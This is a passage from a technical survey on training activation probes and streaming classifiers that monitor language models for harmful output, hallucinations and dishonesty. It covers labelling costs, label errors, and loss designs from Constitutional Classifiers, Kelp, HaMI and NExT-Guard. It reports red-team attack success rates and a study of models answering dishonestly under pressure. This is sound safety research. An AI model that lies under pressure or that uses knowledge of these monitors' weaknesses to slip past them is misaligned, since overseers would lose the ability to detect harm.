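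### The bill for 1,000 texts

A language model can cheaply make judgements that only require reading. *HalluJudge* (2026) reports that judging whether a comment on code is hallucinated costs an average of $0.004 with GPT-5.1 and $0.009 with Gemini 3, with about 3,000 input tokens. The calculation below assumes that any judgement without a web search costs this much.

Checking facts costs more. Prasad and colleagues use one call to extract the details from an answer, then check them in batches of ten, running each batch twice. The botanist's biography has twelve details, so it needs two batches, which means one extraction call and four calls with web search. The five calls cost $0.004 to $0.009 each, and the four searches add $0.035 each at their price of $35 per 1,000 requests, for a total of about 16 to 19 cents.

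The table uses a rate of $25 an hour for human annotators, which is what RAGTruth's annotators were paid according to *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025). The working times are assumptions: one minute to judge a text for harm, two to find where the harm begins, and three to check one detail.

| Label | Judgements per text | 1,000 texts, language model | 1,000 texts, one person |
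|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt or response harmful? | 1 | $4–9 | $420 |
| Where does the harm begin? | 2 by models, 1 by a person | $8–18 | $830 |
| Which of the twelve details are false? | 5 calls, 4 with a search; 12 checks by a person | $160–185 | $15,000 |

Prices change quickly, so the ratios are more useful than the amounts. The second row assumes that two models each quote the first harmful passage, as in HaloGuard 2.0. Qwen3Guard's method is far more expensive because models continue the response from every token. Even with one continuation per token, a 300-token response needs 300 judgements, so 1,000 such responses would cost $1,200 at the lower price.

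The table has no row for "does the response contain a false detail?" because that label costs almost as much as labelling every detail. An annotator has to check all twelve details before answering "no". If two are false, an annotator who checks in random order can stop after 4.3 checks on average. So for factual errors, a developer who pays for reliable response labels can get token labels for little extra.

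Real answers are often longer than the biography. Obeso and colleagues paid about $0.70 to label each answer, which took about 45 seconds, so 1,000 answers would cost $700 and take 12.5 hours if labelled one after another. The answers that Prasad and colleagues labelled contained 65 details on average, which means 14 search requests and $0.49 in search fees alone. That is consistent with a total of $0.70 per answer. At that price, labelling the roughly 22,000 long answers in Obeso and colleagues' training data would have cost about $15,400.

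Checking an answer against a supplied text is much cheaper than searching the web. Rykov and colleagues had GPT-4o mark errors in short answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, giving it both the passage and the correct answer. They estimate that labeling about 70,000 answers this way cost $535, or less than a cent each. They also estimate that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost about $3,000. The true cost was probably higher, because two annotators labeled each of about 5,900 answers, and at $25 an hour $3,000 would cover only 36 seconds per answer for each annotator.

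Quality control can multiply the number of judgements. For FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues had four models judge each candidate transcript and discarded almost two thirds of the candidates, or up to 11 judgements per transcript kept. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes the best labelling models as too expensive for large datasets, so it uses cheaper ones and collects several critiques of each output.

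Expensive labels can pay for themselves if the probe then replaces the annotator. When Prasad and colleagues trained their model to correct itself, the first 300 steps required 9.8 million judgements. Search fees for these would have been about $344,000, whereas computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

### How many texts to label

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, each with one label. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could lead to someone's injury, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B when the models that generated the conversations had a description of the kinds of conversation in the test data.

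| What the probe detects | Examples after which doubling the data adds at most 0.01 AUROC | AUROC on kinds of example left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 110–170 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 110–350 for three of four generating models | 0.86 |
| Replies that follow the instruction | 350 or more; two of four curves still rising at 590 | 0.80 |

Checkervarty attributes the difference to coverage. A reply can fail to follow an instruction in several ways, for example by refusing without good reason or by contradicting a supplied document. For each kind of example, 7 to 11 samples typically gave half of the eventual improvement, whatever the probe had to detect. But examples of one kind of failure to follow instructions only partly helped the probe detect the others, so a mixed dataset had to be about five times as large as one containing only the kind being tested.

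Before paying for a large dataset, a developer can train a probe on one kind of example and test it on the others. If the AUROC is low, the budget should go towards more kinds of example. Labels cost less than a cent each, so going from 110 to 350 texts adds at most about two dollars. Thinking of the right kinds of example and auditing the labels will usually take more effort than labelling more texts. These numbers apply to labels on whole texts, and the study didn't test token labels.

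### The audit of the entity labels

Obeso and colleagues first had a person check 50 random entities that Claude had labelled. The person searched the web without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with 84% of them. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 71% to 92%. Narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 207 entities, which is ten hours of work and $260 under the assumptions above. Checking the same number of harm labels, at one minute each, would cost about $86. That is roughly ten to twenty times the cost of having a language model produce the 1,000 labels.

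This check included only entities that Claude had marked, so it couldn't reveal errors that Claude had overlooked. To measure how often Claude overlooked errors, the researchers planted some. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages in a conversational style, and a model then inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes, at recorded positions. In 100 such texts, the labelling process found 729 of 904 planted errors, or 80.6%. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

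A false alarm rate of 15.8% has serious consequences because most entities are true. The table applies both rates to 1,000 entities.

| | 20% of entities are false | 10% of entities are false |
|---|---|---|
| False entities flagged | 161 of 200 | 81 of 100 |
| True entities flagged | 126 of 800 | 142 of 900 |
| Share of flagged entities that are false | 56% | 36% |

The 84% agreement with a human is consistent with this. If 20% of entities are false, an annotator with these error rates gets 83.5% of labels right, although almost half of its flags are wrong. An annotator that marked everything as supported would get 80% right. An audit should therefore report the two error rates separately.

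All 175 missed errors occurred because Claude hadn't marked the text as an entity. Whenever it did mark a planted error, it gave the right label. Because the loss gives unmarked text little weight, these misses probably harm training less than the false alarms do.

Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Obeso and colleagues warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what models invent. A search will find a page that contradicts a planted wrong date, but it may find nothing that contradicts an invented journal article. Searches also find less about obscure true details, so the false alarm rate could be higher on natural answers. Natural errors may also cluster, since a model that has little information about a botanist can get most of the biography wrong. But the planted errors were meant to be subtle, and some natural ones are blatant.

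The researchers also compared labels from Claude Sonnet 4 with labels from the stronger Claude Opus 4. On 224 answers by Llama-3.1-8B, one probe's AUROC was 0.910 with Sonnet's labels and 0.923 with Opus's. Another probe's AUROC rose from 0.933 to 0.941. The results therefore don't depend much on which of these two models is the annotator. But both models come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the labels are correct.

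Human annotators also disagree more about small pieces of text. Rykov and colleagues note that the two annotators of each RAGTruth response agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans. In their own audit of 100 answers, they divided the number of characters that both annotators had marked by the number that at least one had marked. If one person marks "in 1851" and another only "1851", this gives 4/7, or 57%. The average was 76.8% between humans, and 71.0% between GPT-4o and the humans' combined marks. So GPT-4o comes close to human consistency when it has the source text, which Claude did not have when it searched the web.

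A stronger model disagreed with 0.74% of the FIBS labels, and GPT-4o matched human annotators on 86.7% of the high-stakes inputs. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because each check used a different standard and a different selection of cases.

### Wrong labels in training and testing

Obeso and colleagues say that label errors put a ceiling on performance, limiting both training and evaluation. In training, the effect depends on whether the errors are random. If the annotator wrongly flags 15.8% of true entities at random, the probe minimizes its loss on true entities by scoring them 0.158 instead of 0. This brings the scores closer together but doesn't change their order, and with enough labels the random errors average out.

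Errors with a pattern are worse than random ones. Claude had instructions to be sceptical of very specific or obscure details and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it couldn't confirm them. A probe trained on such labels may learn to treat obscure details as false, and more labels from the same annotator would only reinforce this.

Wrong test labels can make a good probe look bad. Suppose an annotator has checked 100 entities, of which 20 are false and 80 are true. The annotator correctly flags all 20 false entities but also wrongly flags 13 true ones. An ideal probe ranks the 20 false entities above all the true ones and orders the true ones at random. The 20 false entities then rank above every unflagged entity, but the 13 wrongly flagged ones rank above only half of them on average, so the probe's AUROC under these labels is (20 + 6.5)/33, or about 0.80.

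Obeso and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.3-70B did better than that, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact. The real answers may have contained more false entities or fewer wrong flags than this example. With the same false alarm rate, the ideal probe would reach 0.90 if about 39% of the entities were false. Alternatively, the probes may have also learned to predict the annotator's wrong flags, which would raise the measured AUROC without helping anyone find errors. Only a test set with more reliable labels can settle this, so a developer with a limited number of human labels should use them for the test set first and for training second.

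### Cheaper sources of labels

Short trivia answers are much easier to label than long ones. For each question, Obeso and colleagues generated five answers and had a model compare them with the known correct answer. They kept only the questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. At the prices above, this process costs 2 to 5 cents per question and needs no web search.

Labels on short answers are a poor substitute for labels on long ones. When linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B were tested on long answers, those trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers trailed by less than 0.05. One possible reason is that the short data contains only questions the model consistently gets right or wrong, whereas long answers also contain details about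 which it is less certain. Training on both gave the best overall results, so short answers are still useful as a supplement.

Reusing labels from another model's answers worked better. A developer runs the labelled text through the new model, stores its activations and trains a new probe on them. The labels still apply if the new model splits the text into different tokens, because the annotator copied each entity word for word. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters for Mistral-Small-24B on either its own answers or those of Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROC differed by at most 0.02. Liang and Wang reused the published labels to train their Qwen probes.

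The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one model that learned from another's text. A model may represent a wrong date differently when reading it than when inventing it, and this difference could matter more for models with very different knowledge. Labelling a few of the new model's own answers for testing would reveal such a problem.

A developer can also apply a finished probe to another model's answers. Across five models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the probe's own model. This avoids training another probe, but the probe's model must also process every answer, which removes much of the computational advantage of probes. Probes on larger models did better, though they also had more trainable weights in their adapters.

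Smaller datasets may also be enough. For three of the models, the researchers used only 2,000 labelled long answers each, which would cost about $1,400 per model. With adapters, the probes for these models had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact. The Llama-3.1-8B probe also reached 0.89, but with about 25,000 training examples. The models differ, so this isn't a clean test of dataset size, but it suggests starting with a few thousand answers and checking whether more would help.

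### Training with one to ten positive examples

Positive examples can be scarce regardless of the labelling budget, for instance if a model very rarely deceives its users. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether many negative examples can make up for this. They trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B to recognise spam emails, and from Llama-3.3-70B to recognise dishonest answers. In the dishonest answers, the model stated something false under pressure after answering the same question correctly without pressure.

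The researchers trained the probes on between one and 150 positive examples, focusing mainly on one to ten. In one condition, they added 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty, and in the other, they used as many negatives as positives. They repeated this with ten random selections of the data. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

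| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

Extra negatives help most when there are very few positives, but the advantage may not carry over to new kinds of data. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the recall of probes with one to ten positives fell slightly. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives lowered AUROC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059.

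Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best designs, about as much as doubling the real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, and the probes seem to have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

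These results support collecting negatives even when positives are rare, but they don't fully justify calling such probes "reliable", as the study's title does. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. They also kept only examples that the model itself answered correctly, and used one layer per model. A monitor for a subtle kind of deception could need many more positives.

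The negatives in the study also had labels, but a developer might treat all ordinary traffic as negative without checking it. If one in 1,000 ordinary responses is deceptive, a set of 1,750 will include about two deceptive responses wrongly labelled as negative. That is a negligible share of the negatives, but a serious problem if the developer has only three known positives.

### Why 300 tokens are not 300 examples

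Tyagi and Heimersheim's ten positive examples were ten different texts. With token labels, one long citation containing ten false tokens also gives ten positives, but each additional token from the same response adds less information than a token from a new response would, because tokens in one response share a topic, style and author, and attention mixes information between them.

The labels also come in runs. Itkin counted 13,277 hallucinated spans among the 2.3 million tokens of RAGTruth. After a hallucinated token, the next one was also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct token. The average span had 9.4 tokens, so ten positive tokens in such data amount to about one error.

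A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of how much information is left. If any two tokens in a response have a correlation of ρ, then n tokens are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 tokens and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the result is about 19. However long the response is, the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 in this case. The formula applies to averages and treats all pairs of tokens alike, so it can't predict how well a probe will learn, but it explains why a second response is usually worth more than a longer one.

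Token labels still add information, as the experiment with true and false statements suggested. Some of Tyagi and Heimersheim's findings may well apply to tokens, though nobody seems to have tested this. Any token-labelled answer already contains many negatives, but most of those in the biography are words that nobody checked and that are mostly easy to tell apart from a false date. The 30 tokens in correct details are probably much more useful, so a developer with few known errors should collect more correct names and dates, preferably from other answers.

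Dependence between tokens also affects testing. If a developer randomly assigns 20% of all tokens to the test set, a five-token span has a 67% chance of being split between the training and test data. The probe can then score well by detecting a name that was in its training data. Developers therefore have to keep all tokens of a response, and all answers to the same prompt, in the same set. Prasad and colleagues generated four answers per prompt and divided their data by prompt. Error margins should also come from resampling whole responses, because treating each token as independent makes them far too narrow.

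For a fixed budget, checking a few details in many answers can be better than checking every detail in a few. Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 checks, and the correlation between details in the same biography is 0.2, which is again an assumption. By the same formula, checking all twelve details in 1,000 biographies is equivalent to 3,750 independent checks, while checking four details in each of 3,000 biographies is equivalent to 7,500. The training loss then has to leave out the unchecked details, because labeling them 0 by default would train the probe to treat them all as correct.

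## Training token scores from labels on whole texts

A monitor that scores every token is easiest to train on token labels, but developers often have only one label per text. Synthetic data can provide that label without anyone reading the text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers wrote lists of permitted and restricted content for an Anthropic monitor. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model then generated questions and answers for each category, so the researchers knew which texts were meant to be harmful, but nobody had marked where in each text the harm was.

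### Copying the label to every token

The simplest solution is to give every token the label of its text. For a text with label y and T tokens, the loss is

L = CE(y, p₁) + CE(y, p₂) + … + CE(y, p_T)

where pₜ is the score at token t. Sharma and colleagues start from this loss. Their classifier for responses is a fine-tuned language model instead of a probe, and at each token it estimates whether the complete response will be harmful.

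Copying a text's label to each of its tokens works when the label is 0, because a text without errors has no false tokens, but a copied 1 is usually wrong. In the botanist's biography, all 300 tokens get a 1, although only six belong to false details. The other 294 labels are all too high, so adding more biographies labelled this way won't cancel out the errors.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the problem with two texts that share a harmless opening. Suppose two answers begin with the same 50 tokens, and then one becomes harmful while the other stays harmless. As with "two chambers" and "two atria", the probe can't tell the shared tokens apart, and its total loss at each one is

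−log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5, although the opening is harmless.

A score of 0.5 is a correct forecast for these two texts, but it is a poor basis for an alarm because it depends on the mix of training data. Developers often train on similar numbers of harmful and harmless texts, whereas harmful texts are rare in ordinary traffic. A threshold above 0.5 could in principle solve this, since tokens that occur only in harmful texts can score close to 1. But a linear probe uses the same weights for every token, and the weights that best fit thousands of ambiguous openings may not best separate harmful tokens from harmless ones.

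### When one positive token is enough

Multiple-instance learning makes a weaker assumption than copied labels do. It assumes that a text is positive if and only if at least one of its tokens is. If yₜ is the unknown label of token t, then

y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_T)

Every token in a negative text should get a low score, while at least one token in a positive text should get a high score. The probe has to learn which tokens should score high during training. The usual method is to score every token, take the highest score as the text's score, and compare it with the label.

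The assumption fits a text with a single false date. If a biography is correct except for the year of birth, correcting the year removes the only false token and changes the text's label from 1 to 0. But through attention, the activation at the next full stop can also reflect the error, and a high score there lowers the loss just as much. A probe can therefore learn to classify the text correctly while giving its highest score to the full stop instead of the year.

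The assumption fails when harm arises only from a combination. Suppose one sentence gives a woman's address and another says that she is alone every evening. Either can be harmless, but together they could help a stalker. The training data contains three texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| Address only | 0 |
| Evening routine only | 0 |
| Address and evening routine | 1 |

If the address always scores a and the routine always scores b, both scores must be low to fit the first two texts. But the higher of the two must be high to fit the third, so no scores fit all three.

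Attention can partly solve this. If the address comes first, the activations in the second sentence can reflect it, so the routine can get a higher score than it would alone. This works only if the monitored model has combined the two facts in its activations. Even then, the probe would mark only the second sentence, although deleting either sentence would make the text harmless. If a text misleads by omission, it contains no positive token.

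### The highest score so far

Sharma and colleagues replace the score at each token with the highest score up to that point:

pₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the classifier's own score for token t. This matches how a streaming monitor works, because once the monitor has stopped a response, low scores on the remaining tokens can't undo the decision.

The running maximum also reduces the problem of shared openings, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose both answers have 300 tokens, and every token in the 50-token opening scores p. After the opening, the harmful answer scores higher than p and the harmless one scores lower. In the harmful answer, p is the highest score so far at 50 positions, all with the label 1. In the harmless answer, it remains the highest score at all 300 positions, with the label 0. The part of the loss that depends on p is

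−50 log p − 300 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 50/350, or about 0.14. That is much better than 0.5, but the loss still penalises low scores before the harm begins.

Like the span maximum that Obeso and colleagues use for entities, the running maximum adjusts the classifier only through the highest-scoring token, so Sharma and colleagues also introduce it gradually:

pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

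The weight ω starts at 0, which is the same as copying the label, and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

Sharma and colleagues report that the running maximum improved performance. Their complete system, which also has a separate classifier for prompts, refused an additional 0.38% of production traffic and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

### Smoothing and softmax weights

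For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The labels describe exchanges, because a response such as "Yes, but use twice as much" can't be judged without the question. They had earlier compared two systems of separate language models, one that judged prompts and responses separately and one that judged each response together with its prompt. People paid to attack the first system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, compared with 2 in 226,000 for the second.

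That is less than half the rate, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. If both systems had the same underlying rate, the second would have 2 or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time. The second system also used a larger model to check responses. Because its classifier had no special training for exchanges, the comparison is better evidence about what a classifier should read than about how to label its training data.

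The probe's labels came from another classifier, which gave each exchange a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary labels of 0 or 1 worked about as well. The researchers used about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more didn't improve the probe.

They made two changes to the simple method of copying labels. The first is to average the probe's output over 16 tokens. Let zₜ = w·hₜ + b be the logit, which is the number that the sigmoid function turns into a probability. The smoothed logit is

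z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

If one token has a logit of +10 and the 15 before it have −3, the average is about −2.2, or a probability of 0.10. Without smoothing, that token would have a probability above 0.999 and could block a harmless response.

Smoothing delays correct alarms too. If the logits jump from −3 to +3 when the harm begins, the average doesn't rise above 0 until the ninth harmful token. The delay hardly matters for instructions that run to several hundred tokens, but the same window could miss short factual errors entirely. If a wrong year has two tokens at +3, surrounded by tokens at −3, the average never rises above −2.25.

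The second change is to weight each token's loss by its smoothed logit:

L = Σₜ wₜ CE(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

These are softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1. A very low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, and a very high τ weights all tokens almost equally. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

Suppose a harmful text has 50 opening tokens with smoothed logits of −3 and 10 harmful tokens with smoothed logits of +3. Each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its smoothed logit, so the opening tokens contribute 50 × e^(−3), or about 2.5, and the harmful ones contribute 10 × e³, or about 201. The opening tokens get 1.2% of the total weight, compared with 83% if all tokens counted equally. With a temperature of 3, their share would be 40%.

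The table shows the loss for this text and for a harmless text to which the probe wrongly gives the same scores.

| Weighting | Harmful text (label 1) | Harmless text (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.55 | 0.55 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.09 | 3.01 |

With equal weights, the probe gets a large penalty for correctly scoring the opening low and a much smaller one for ten false alarms. Softmax weights reverse this because they depend on the logit itself, not on its distance from zero. If a confident "harmless" counted as much as a confident "harmful", all 60 tokens would have equal weight and the opening would again have 83% of the total.

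At the start of training, all logits are close to zero, so the weights are almost equal. They become uneven only as the probe learns to separate the tokens, so this loss presumably doesn't need a planned transition like the one for the running maximum.

In a harmful text, softmax weights remove the penalty for low scores on tokens before the harm begins, but they don't penalise high scores on those tokens. They therefore don't prevent the shortcut found in HaloGuard 2.0, and the training data still needs harmless texts with similar openings.

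Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers. They set the thresholds so that each probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most. The combination also did better than the running maximum, with or without a gradual transition. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks through, and using fewer layers increased that share.

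An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, whether on the first token or where the harm began. The comparison therefore measures how well a probe classifies whole exchanges, but not how well it locates the harm.

The production version monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a trial on one month of real traffic, its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. About one escalated case in 110 ended in a refusal, so the probe would be far too strict by itself. The probe saves compute. The system with the probe needs 3.5% of the compute of the previous generation, compared with 27.8% for a two-stage system without one. The low refusal rate isn't mainly due to the probe, because Anthropic's three comparison systems without probes refused between 0.036% and 0.073%.

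### Fixed labels at the start and end

The monitor in *Kelp* uses an assumption about order. Li, Wu and colleagues assume that a harmful response begins harmlessly, becomes harmful at some point and then counts as harmful until the end. They train the monitor only on response labels, which a language model, Kimi-K2, assigned. The loss has three parts:

L = A + λ₁S + λ₂F

- A is the average cross-entropy for the first ten tokens, which always get the label 0, and the last ten, which get the label of the response.
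- S is the average absolute change in the score from one token to the next. It discourages scores that jump up and down.
- F is the average of max(0, sₜ₋₁ − sₜ), which penalises only falling scores.

The formula for F here follows the description in the text of *Kelp*. The formula printed in the paper has the terms in the opposite order, so it would penalise rising scores unless the score measures harmlessness. Anyone reproducing the method should check the order in the code.

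Labeling the first ten tokens 0, whatever follows, solves part of the shared-opening problem. But these labels are wrong if a response is harmful from the start, as nearly all unsafe responses in HaloGuard 2.0's first training set are. The resulting delay in detecting harm should be short, since only ten tokens are affected.

The loss doesn't determine where the score rises between the two ends. Suppose the score goes from −3 to +3 without ever falling. Its changes add up to 6 whether it jumps at token 50, jumps at token 250 or climbs steadily, so S is the same in all three cases and F is zero. Where the score rises depends on what the monitor can detect in the activations and what it has learned from other responses.

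The monitor is a small recurrent network with 20 million parameters. It carries a memory from one token to the next, so an earlier harmful sentence can keep later scores high. Li, Wu and colleagues tested the memory and the loss separately. The simpler network in the table reads each token on its own, and the ordinary loss uses only the final token. The table gives F1 scores, counting a response as flagged if any of its tokens is flagged.

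| Network and loss | WildGuard | S-Eval | MMSafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, ordinary loss | 0.498 | 0.784 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| No memory, Kelp's loss | 0.412 | 0.853 | 0.749 | 0.751 |
| Memory, ordinary loss | 0.509 | 0.901 | 0.729 | 0.760 |
| Memory, Kelp's loss | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.802 | 0.803 |

The combination is best on all four datasets, but the new loss by itself lowers F1 on WildGuard. This may be because the last ten tokens of a harmful response get a label of 1 even when the response ends with a polite sentence. A network with memory can use what came before, but one without memory has to find traces of the earlier harm in the current activation. Copying Kelp's loss without its memory may therefore be a mistake for a simple linear probe.

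Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that the loss contributes most to streaming performance, but their results only partly support this. When each is applied alone to the simpler network, the memory improves performance more than the loss does on three of the four datasets. On WildGuard, however, nearly all of the improvement requires both.

All the test data has one label per response, so the scores measure only whether the monitor flagged the right responses. A flag 100 tokens too early would still count as correct.

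### The highest-scoring tokens and the highest features

HaMI applies multiple-instance learning to invented facts. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, trained a small neural network that scores every token of an answer. Instead of using only the highest score, they average the k highest, where k is one tenth of the number of tokens, rounded down, plus one. If S₁ is this average for a hallucinated answer and S₀ is the average for a correct one, the main part of the loss is

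L = 1 − S₁ + S₀

With S₁ = 0.8 and S₀ = 0.3, the loss is 0.5. Training raises the scores of the selected tokens in the hallucinated answer. It lowers the scores of those selected in the correct answer, which are the tokens that look most like errors. A second part of the loss penalises squared differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens.

The choice of k suits the short answers in the study. Answers in the main comparison of token choices averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, so k was typically 2. For the 300-token biography, k would be 31. Only six of its tokens belong to false details, so at least 25 of the selected tokens would be correct or irrelevant, and training would raise their scores too.

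Niu and colleagues compared this selection with probes at fixed positions, using two language models and two sets of questions. Selecting tokens gave an AUROC that was on average 0.018 higher than using the last token and 0.049 higher than using the first. HaMI also generates repeated answers to each question and scales the activations by how often those answers agree in meaning, and these figures include that scaling. Without it, the AUROC fell by 0.020 to 0.043. In three of the four comparisons, the scaling therefore helped more than selecting tokens instead of using the last one.

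All of these results are for whole answers. The evidence that HaMI selects the right tokens consists of highlighted examples, in which the highest scores are on or near the words that answer the question.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) re-examines HaMI and proposes an alternative that doesn't need repeated answers. HaMI scores each token and then combines the scores. The alternative first computes up to several hundred features for each token, then takes the highest value of each feature across the text:

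vⱼ = maxₜ max(0, Wⱼ·hₜ), z = w·v

Wⱼ is the list of weights for feature j, and z is the score of the whole text. The main experiments use 256 features. Different features can come from different tokens, so the probe can recognise the harmful combination of address and routine. Let feature 1 be 1 if the text contains the address and feature 2 be 1 if it contains the routine. If z is their sum, it is 1 for either sentence alone and 2 for both, so a threshold of 1.5 classifies all three texts correctly.

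The disadvantage is that individual tokens no longer have scores. A developer can trace which token supplied each feature, but this may produce a long list of tokens, none of which explains the classification by itself.

The study also gives a mathematical reason why averaging can be a problem. If only s of T tokens contribute to the features, averaging divides their combined contribution by T. The squared length of the gradient, which determines how strongly a text can change the probe, is then larger for the maximum than for the average by a factor on the order of (T/s)². For six relevant tokens out of 300, (T/s)² is 2,500. But the proof assumes that all other tokens contribute exactly zero, which is unlikely in real activations, and the measured differences in accuracy are much smaller.

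The feature-wise maximum beat HaMI without repeated answers in all 12 comparisons, which covered four sets of short questions and three language models. Its average advantage was 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, depending on the model. HaMI with repeated answers did better than the feature-wise maximum on the smallest model and worse on the two larger ones. It processed fewer than 0.3 answers per second, compared with several thousand for the feature-wise maximum.

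The table shows AUROC on LongFact answers of up to 1,024 tokens. HaMI's results don't use repeated answers, which made almost no difference here.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| HaMI | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| Average of each feature | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Highest value of each feature | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

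Reading the whole answer is clearly better than reading only its end. The ranking among the other three methods is less certain because the training data for the two larger models contained few hallucinated answers of this length (only 69 for the 12B model).

Whether the maximum does better than the average also depends on whether it is taken before or after features are computed. In 12 comparisons on short answers, the maximum did better than the average in all 12 when the researchers computed features first, but worse in nine when they took the maximum of the raw activations first. Taking the maximum of raw activations mixes numbers from different tokens before the probe can detect any pattern within one token.

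As in the original HaMI study, every result is for whole answers. The researchers leave locating individual errors to future work.

### NExT-Guard's selected features

In NExT-Guard, Fang and colleagues avoid training a token classifier by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. It learns this by reconstructing activations, without labels. The features often correspond to recognisable concepts, and some may respond to violence or fraud.

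The researchers use labelled texts to find these features. For each text, they record the highest value that each feature reaches at any token. They then compare unsafe and safe texts:

dⱼ = (mean in unsafe texts − mean in safe texts) / (standard deviation in unsafe texts + standard deviation in safe texts)

Suppose a feature's highest value averages 4 in unsafe texts and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Then d = (4 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1. A feature with the same difference in averages but larger standard deviations gets a lower d. The researchers typically keep the 32 features with the highest d. A token's score is the sum of these features' values at that token, each multiplied by its d. The monitor stops the response when the score exceeds a threshold.

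Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, but this is true only of its last step. The method as a whole requires labelled texts and a trained autoencoder. The main version also uses activations from Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a language model already trained to recognise unsafe text. That guard model may not be essential, since F1 was still between 80 and 85 out of 100 with features from the middle or late layers of the ordinary Qwen3-8B model.

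On three collections of responses, NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming monitor trained on token labels. Nearly all of this advantage comes from one collection:

| Monitor | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 |

Qwen3Guard would be slightly ahead if SafeRLHF were excluded. Fang and colleagues chose their features on the training portions of existing safety datasets. If these included SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard may have benefited from learning that dataset's definition of "unsafe". The results therefore show that a monitor can do well without token labels, but not that it generally does better.

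Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by about 20 points on average, while layer 27 performed similarly to layer 18. Fang and colleagues also tried to create token labels from text labels. They selected the three features that best predicted whether a text was unsafe, and labelled a token unsafe if one of these features was active on it and the whole text was unsafe. A classifier trained on these labels had an average F1 of 82.0 on responses, slightly below the simpler method. Using the text labels removed false alarms in safe texts, but it couldn't correct the label when a feature was active on the wrong token in an unsafe text.

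NExT-Guard is the only method here that researchers compared with human marks within the text. In the 300 responses described earlier, the positions of its first alarms had a similar distribution to those of the first tokens that people had marked as unsafe. This is encouraging, but the distributions can match even if every alarm is in the wrong place. Suppose the harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another. A monitor that fires at 80% in the first and 20% in the second would match the distribution exactly, despite firing far too late in the first response and far too early in the second.

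## Combining token scores into one verdict

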